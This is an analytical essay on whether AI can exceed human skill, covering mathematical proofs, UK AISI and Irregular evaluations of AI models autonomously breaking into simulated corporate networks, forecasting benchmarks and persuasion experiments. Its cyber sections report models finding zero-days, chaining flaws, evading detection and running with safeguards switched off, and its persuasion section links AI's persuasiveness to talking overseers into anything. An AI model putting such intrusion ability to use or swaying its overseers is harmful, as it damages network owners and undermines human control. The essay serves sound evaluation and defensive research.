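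Proving statements is also only part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that another of Epoch's tests relies on an editorial board of mathematicians to judge which results matter. The First Proof project has expert referees grade ordinary written proofs for novelty and clarity as well as correctness. In its second round, AI systems earned at least one passing grade on 7 of 10 problems. Such judgments are slower and more subjective than Lean's proof checks, so they are harder to train on.

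### How fast and how far past people

There is now strong evidence for claim 1, that human level is not the limit, when the task is proving well-defined statements. AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. But a person chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and another person, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may have proved it alone, without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes his 900-page draft, which mathematicians are still checking. There is much less evidence that AI systems surpass people at choosing which questions to ask.

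AI also progressed as fast as claim 2 requires, even in calendar time. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 and the Riemann proof in November were six months apart, well within the year that Yudkowsky would count as rapid. But claim 2 is about getting near the limit, and AI has been shown to do that only on tests such as Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra's failures on the Erdős problems suggest that even a model with a nearly perfect test score was still far from the limit.

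Hundreds of old problems have been solved since September, and that number and speed are the evidence for claim 3. Keating's comment suggests that in at least one important case people already had most of the ideas. Mathematicians had evidently left a lot undone that was possible with existing knowledge. It is unknown how much more a better system could do, and there is no reason to think it is only a little.

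Yudkowsky says people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove it doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Mathematics alone cannot settle that disagreement, because a failed proof attempt uses only computing time and harms nobody. A system can therefore make thousands of mistakes on the way to a result, which it could not do in a laboratory or a negotiation.

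## Breaking into computer networks

A failed attempt to break into a simulated network harms nobody, so a model can practise intrusion as easily as it can practise proofs. It is also easy to check whether the model obtained the protected password or file. Unlike a proof, however, a successful intrusion into a real network can do immediate damage. Of the skills that could make an AI system dangerous, network intrusion has the strongest evidence of fast progress.

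An intruder has to find a vulnerability, a weakness in a piece of software or in how someone has set it up. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. The intruder then needs an exploit, a way of using the vulnerability to make the system do something its owner does not allow. Taking over a company's network usually means chaining many such steps across many machines.

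Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that often tests models before their release. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve hidden text from a system it should not be able to read. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

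### Doubling times

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks progress with time horizons. Researchers measure each task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks and estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. This time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

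In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d),

so the revision raised the yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. A horizon of 16 minutes would reach 45 minutes after a year at the old rate and 94 minutes at the new one.

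Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress was still faster than forecast, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because the test has become too easy for them. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted its limit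 on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the results comparable between models but lowers them. Without it, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. So the test can show that the latest models passed a certain point, but not how far past it they are. The test's tasks are also self-contained puzzles, which cover only some of what a real attack requires.

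### The Last Ones

To test longer attacks, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

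The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of those about 18% of the time by luck. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had finished it before. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

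The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because it had weaknesses for the models to find, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for telling the best models apart.

### Zero Energy

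AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence. AISI published results for the hardest range, Zero Energy, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

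Zero Energy's builders, unlike those of earlier ranges, did not plant a route for the models to find. The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route, according to a second-hand summary in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no hints.

The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

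| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The people who made the prediction had built the test and followed the field closely for three years, so their surprise is evidence that progress was fast.

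The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Because there was no planted route to recognise, they could not have succeeded just by recalling a standard solution.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Either way, no model had a comparable success rate in April, even on the easier range. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, so the gain was rapid by Yudkowsky's standard.

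The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July and failed every time, is even sharper. But results can change this suddenly without an equally sudden change in skill, because Zero Energy counts only complete break-ins. If an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing the attack is p³². That is about 3% when p is 90% and about 72% when p is 99%. The formula exaggerates the effect, because a real intruder can retry a failed step. But it shows how a moderate gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure into likely success, which the network's owner would still experience as a sudden change.

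The five months spent building the network are also not directly comparable with the five hours of the fastest attack. A comparison with people would need the time that skilled human attackers take to break into the network. The NCSC's review comes a little closer, but studying a design is a different task from attacking a running system for 15 hours.

The success rate also can't measure further improvement once it reaches 100%. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one cut the median time by nearly two thirds and the median cost by about 60%. An attacker who is already certain to succeed can still benefit from faster, cheaper attacks.

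### How realistic was the test?

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round such safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse. Safeguards limit who can use a skill without making the model less capable, and they offer little protection once open-weight models catch up, which the NCSC expects during 2027.

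A mistake in the setup also made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside a network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. AISI's own review missed the mistake, and administrators of real networks make similar ones, so the mistake does not make the scenario unrealistic.

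The absence of defenders is probably a bigger limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team investigated alarms or shut the intruder out. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to do both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he pointed out that detecting an attack helps only if somebody responds in time, and many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

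The simulated network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to check who is logging in, so the same attack might not work on them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. But Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. Haigh thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many live ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks without human help.

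AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. So the test may understate both the models' skill and the difficulty of attacking a network that people are defending. It cannot show which effect is larger.

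### Attacks on real software

A simulated network can be unrealistic in ways its builders do not notice. The security company Irregular avoids part of this problem by testing models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber test, Irregular gives a model a security goal, such as running a forbidden command, without planting a weakness in the system. Some challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, and others require it to exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

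Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
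| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The number of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. This is a large gain, but it looks much more gradual than the jump between the same two models on Zero Energy, from no successes to no failures. FrontierCyber has many separate challenges, so partial progress shows up in the score.

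Irregular based the difficulty labels on its predictions of how hard each challenge would be, and the models' results did not always match them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, which shows that the test contains targets well beyond both. This result doesn't show how long those targets will remain out of reach, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

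GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database system and another in part of a common browser. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone change text messages that it had permission only to read. Irregular is reporting all of them to the makers. The browser result would not have allowed a complete attack on an ordinary user, because the test had turned off a protective layer around the browser.

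Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network that the same model broke into every time. Both findings can be true if hardening a network is more difficult than hardening a single product. A network's owner has to secure every machine and every connection between them, and an intruder can look for a combination that somebody overlooked.

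Between these two models, the ability to get through defences rose sharply, but the score for evading detection barely changed. This matters for Zero Energy's main caveat, because evasion is the skill a security team would test most. Irregular did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer and may be better at evasion.

### A limit that moves

The limit for an attacker is the best result possible against a particular network's defences, whereas the best possible result in noughts and crosses is always the same. Even a perfect attacker could not break into a network with no weaknesses. The limit changes whenever defenders fix a weakness or developers add new code.

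Defences usually don't change during a test. For example, nobody repaired Zero Energy while the models were attacking it. In practice, defenders do make repairs, but if companies repair only the weaknesses they already know about, new attacks may still get through, as KataGo's developer found.

An AI system's perfect score on older software vulnerabilities can be a poor guide to how well it exploits new ones. In ExploitBench, a model has to write a working exploit from a description of each of 41 known vulnerabilities in a piece of browser software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, perhaps because developers had strengthened the software. The model may also have read about the older ones during training,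 in which case part of the 100% reflects memory. The two scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A model with a low score can also be closer to the limit than it appears. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym. The test's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in it let an intruder take control under its standard conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If OpenAI used the same conditions, the best possible score would be about 65%, and GPT-6 Astra would already have reached about two thirds of it.

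Unlike poker players, defenders can also change the game, for example by disconnecting a machine from the internet or shutting down a service they no longer need. No amount of skill lets a remote attacker exploit something it cannot reach. Much of the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy is of this kind, though Haigh admits that none of the advice is new. An organisation that follows it lowers the limit on what any attacker can achieve, including those with better models than today's, but may have to give up services that its customers or staff rely on.

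### Can defenders use up the flaws?

A finished program has a finite amount of code, so it has a finite number of flaws to find and repair. If defenders use AI to find them all first, attackers will have far fewer to exploit. But developers keep changing software, and each change can add new flaws.

In a simple model of software repair, developers add *a* flaws to a program each month, and defenders find and fix a share *f* of the existing flaws. The number of flaws levels off at *a*/*f*, when fixes match additions. With 10 new flaws a month and a repair rate of 5%, the program levels off at 200 flaws. If AI raises the repair rate to 50%, that number falls to 20. If AI also lets developers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, it is 40. Better repair can therefore greatly reduce the number of flaws, but it won't eliminate them unless developers catch new flaws before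 releasing the code.

There is some evidence that AI can find nearly all the flaws in a well-maintained program. The maintainers of curl, a code library that many people have audited, reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. This is encouraging for defenders, but a stronger model might still find flaws that all these tools missed.

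Most software has had much less attention and seems to have many vulnerabilities left to find. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own products. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Some of the bugs the model found had survived for years in heavily tested software, which suggests that the limit for finding flaws is well above what human testers had achieved.

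The rise may be due as much to money as to the model's skill. Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that older models would have found the same flaws with a similar budget. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic publicised. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. The cause of the improvement may not matter much to defenders. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said that the latest models did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks.

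The NCSC's Paul Chichester is also optimistic about this use of AI. He said that government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken them weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the NCSC and AISI say they also expect AI to help strengthen systems and detect threats.

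Attackers have the same tools, though. Google has disrupted a campaign that used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, and AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. These cases show that AI-assisted attacks work outside simulations. They don't show how often such attacks succeed or whether they are increasing faster than repairs are.

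Attackers also need only one way in. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one first. The chance that they find all 20 first is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Defenders' odds improve when an attack requires several flaws in a row, because fixing any one of them stops the attack. But Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that Mythos Preview was good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack, which makes it riskier to delay fixing the minor ones.

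Even when defenders find a flaw first, the repair protects only those who install it. Publishing a repair also reveals to attackers that the flaw exists, and often gives them clues about where it is. The clearest recent gains in AI have been in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its evidence of a jump in discovering flaws was much less certain. A burst of AI-assisted discovery could therefore help attackers for a while, if it gives them many published flaws to exploit before people update their machines.

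Counts of recorded vulnerabilities do not show whether defenders are keeping ahead of attackers, because they leave out flaws that attackers keep secret and machines that nobody has updated. A better measure would be how long each flaw remains unrepaired on real networks after someone has learned to exploit it. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. A large software company may manage that by using AI to write and test repairs, but a hospital cannot if it depends on a machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, however quickly AI finds the flaw. In such cases, the NCSC advises replacing the machine or disconnecting it.

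## Forecasting and persuasion, where people were said to be near the limit

Skill can't help an attacker break into a network that has no weaknesses, or help a forecaster predict the toss of a fair coin. If wars and elections are mostly as unpredictable as coin tosses, an AI system could match the best human forecasters and then have almost no room to improve. Claim 3, that the limit lies far above people, would then be false in an area where many people expect superhuman AI to matter.

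### The near-the-limit argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend roughly this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they name speed as the main human weakness. Speed explains why computers beat people so badly at chess, but they think it is irrelevant to most other work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

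In many other areas, they argue, most of the error is irreducible and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They name two such areas and make a prediction about each:

- In forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans". They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
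- AI will also not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction about persuasion supports their broader argument that people can keep AI under control, which would be harder if an AI could talk its overseers into anything. They concede that both predictions are imprecise. For example, they are unsure how much to allow for minor human failings, such as a persuader's impatience or a forecaster's poor calibration. Events that a poorly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance might happen only 60% of the time.

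*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed was not what held people back in predicting protein structures or proving theorems, and that people can't judge how random the world is from their limited understanding of it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in general, but finds no decisive refutation of this prediction and calls it a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, the same may happen in other skills.

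### What a perfect forecaster would score

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting skill, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome from the first section, so lower scores are better. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the best possible expected score was 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 instead has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

An error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the score by only 0.01. If the best people typically make errors of that size, even a perfect forecaster would improve on their scores by less than 5%. Such a small advantage would also be hard to detect. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who always says 0.6 would beat the perfect one about 22% of the time, by luck.

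But 0.21 is the limit only for someone who knows nothing beyond the 0.7. Suppose the event is a candidate's victory and few people read the local polls. Reading them would raise a forecaster's estimate of the candidate's chance from 0.7 to 0.9 in half of such races and lower it to 0.5 in the other half. The best expected score is then 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. Reading the polls therefore improves the best expected score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7.

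The argument that people are near the limit therefore depends both on randomness and on people having found and used most of the relevant information available. A machine that reads much more than people do could beat them even if it reasoned no better.

### Weather and chaos

In some systems, extra information helps less and less. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements twice as accurate would extend the forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten days would require measurements 32 times as accurate. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

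A machine-learned weather model also starts from imperfect measurements, so its errors will grow however well it reasons. It can still improve forecasts within the 15-day limit. That limit is an estimate, which depends on how accurately anyone can measure the atmosphere and how fast the errors really grow. Some long-range questions are easy despite the chaos. For example, anyone with old records can estimate how many wet days London will have next April, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

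Nobody has a comparable estimate for politics. The closest evidence comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were evidently far from the limit. The study did not show how close superforecasters were to it, so that has to be tested with machines.

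### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Both estimate the probabilities of future events, so no model can have memorised the answers. Software generates some of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

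In March 2026 superforecasters still led on both kinds of question, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced overall parity. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

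FRI tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the test cannot rule out small real differences.

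Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because many concern unusual, one-off events. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

The speed surprised some good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* notes that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one or two. Even the institute's own trend line had pointed to mid-2027.

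### The superforecasters' objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement. It has a commercial interest in the matter, but two of its objections are directly relevant to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The human forecasts all date from July 2024. FRI estimates statistically how those forecasters would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and keep revising. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction most strongly about teams, which ForecastBench did not test.

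The comparison is also partly unfair to the models. A reader of FRI's earlier post pointed out that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of many people's forecasts. A median cancels out some individual mistakes, so the humans had one of the advantages of a team even without discussion.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current price, which is a forecast. For example, if a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 70 cents, the price implies a probability of about 70%. A model that repeats the price gets a respectable score without any forecasting skill. FRI had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown.

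Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus had allowed for the number of comparisons. A Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This is what one would expect if the AI system, the superforecasters and the market were all near the limit, but it would also happen if the test had too few questions to reveal a modest advantage.

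*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published preprint, measures how much forecasts from models and superforecasters would improve a prediction based on the market price. It reports that models added almost nothing in any of 25 rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. However, the superforecaster figure comes from a single round, and the preprint appeared before FRI announced parity.

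Good Judgment's favourite example shows how little one event can prove. Before the US Federal Reserve's decision of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%, while forecasts from an AI system tested by the Financial Times fluctuated below 90%. The Fed cut rates. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, a forecast of 100% would therefore score 0 and a forecast of 90% would score 0.01. A single wrong forecast of 100% would score 1, which is a hundred times that difference.

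### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus holds a contest each season in which people and AI systems answer the same fifty or so questions. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. A bot won the summer contest on 5 September, though Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Bots also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised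 more than $15 million between them.

The placings do not show how much better the winning bot was, and luck matters in a contest this short. Only two of the ten best people in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer contest, and Preseen's bot had dropped from third to 40th. The scoring also gave machines one advantage. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, so it helped to update forecasts often, and a bot can check the news all day.

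The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus separately compares AI with selected professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals beat the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that the gap did not clearly narrow. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its wider community in April 2026 and the professionals by the middle of 2027. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the best AI systems scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals 36. AI was gaining 0.9 points a month, so at that rate it would match the professionals in about six months.

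A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. Its conclusion is less certain for conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the risk of a stock market crash. Governments often need this kind of forecast. About a year earlier, FRI found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts the blog consulted thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them. Nobody has yet had time to test AI properly on forecasts several years ahead.

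### Where the machines' advantage comes from

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says a bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He used to think human judgement would keep people ahead, but now suspects that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do.

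This fits the example of the local polls. The Amharic election results were public, but few forecasters could have read them, so the bot had more information than most of its rivals. The same writer lists flaws that developers could probably fix, such as web pages the bots cannot open, and infers from them that AI is not close to its limit. He has a stake in the success of one of the companies, and he calls the tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

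Profits on prediction markets also suggest that public forecasts can be improved. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. This is possible even though nobody was found to beat the market price on ForecastBench, because a trader can skip the questions on which the price looks right. The profit is only partly evidence of accuracy, because speed also helps. Astral Codex Ten notes that a bot can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person needs hours for each.

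### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claimed in 2026 that the prediction about forecasting was already being falsified, because AI had passed the public's median forecast and was about a year behind superforecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would be behind superforecasters, so this evidence showed only that the gap was closing.

The later results are a stronger challenge to the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitics. The prediction still stands, because AI has so far only roughly matched them, and on a mixture of questions about finance, sport, climate and politics. A fair test would need current superforecasters, working in teams with simple software, to answer many geopolitical questions alongside the best AI systems. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, although Good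 Judgment expects it to repeat the old flaws. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares three AI systems with political experts and the Metaculus community, but it has expert forecasts for only six events. By the earlier calculation, even a test with fifty questions would often rank the worse of two good forecasters first.

The test also needs a rule about which tools people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can meaningfully surpass the intelligence of people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. If a superhuman forecasting bot counted as one of the "simple automated tools", no result could prove the prediction wrong.

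The prediction looks stronger than the reason given for it. Teams beat individuals, and bots gain from sources that people never read, so individual experts were not using all the available information. No one yet knows how much the unused information could improve forecasts on geopolitical questions. Researchers could estimate this only after AI systems had either clearly outperformed the best teams or stayed level with them for a few years.

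### Persuading strangers

Irreducible error is hard to apply to persuasion, where the aim is to change an outcome rather than predict it. Even if people are too unpredictable for a machine to manipulate precisely, a persuader only has to raise the odds of the outcome it wants. The comparable limit is the largest change of mind that any conversation could produce, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

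Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and one built for formal debate could not match professional debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models against people with strong reasons to win. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The partner was either an AI model or a human persuader, and the participant was not told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

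The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other persuaders were selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations each. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

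| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. The last row makes a stricter comparison, between the debaters and AI in the same experiment. There, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap without closing it. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

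Among people initially opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. These are large effects for 15 minutes of text conversation, though the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. The persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either the debaters or the AI.

### An advantage of speed

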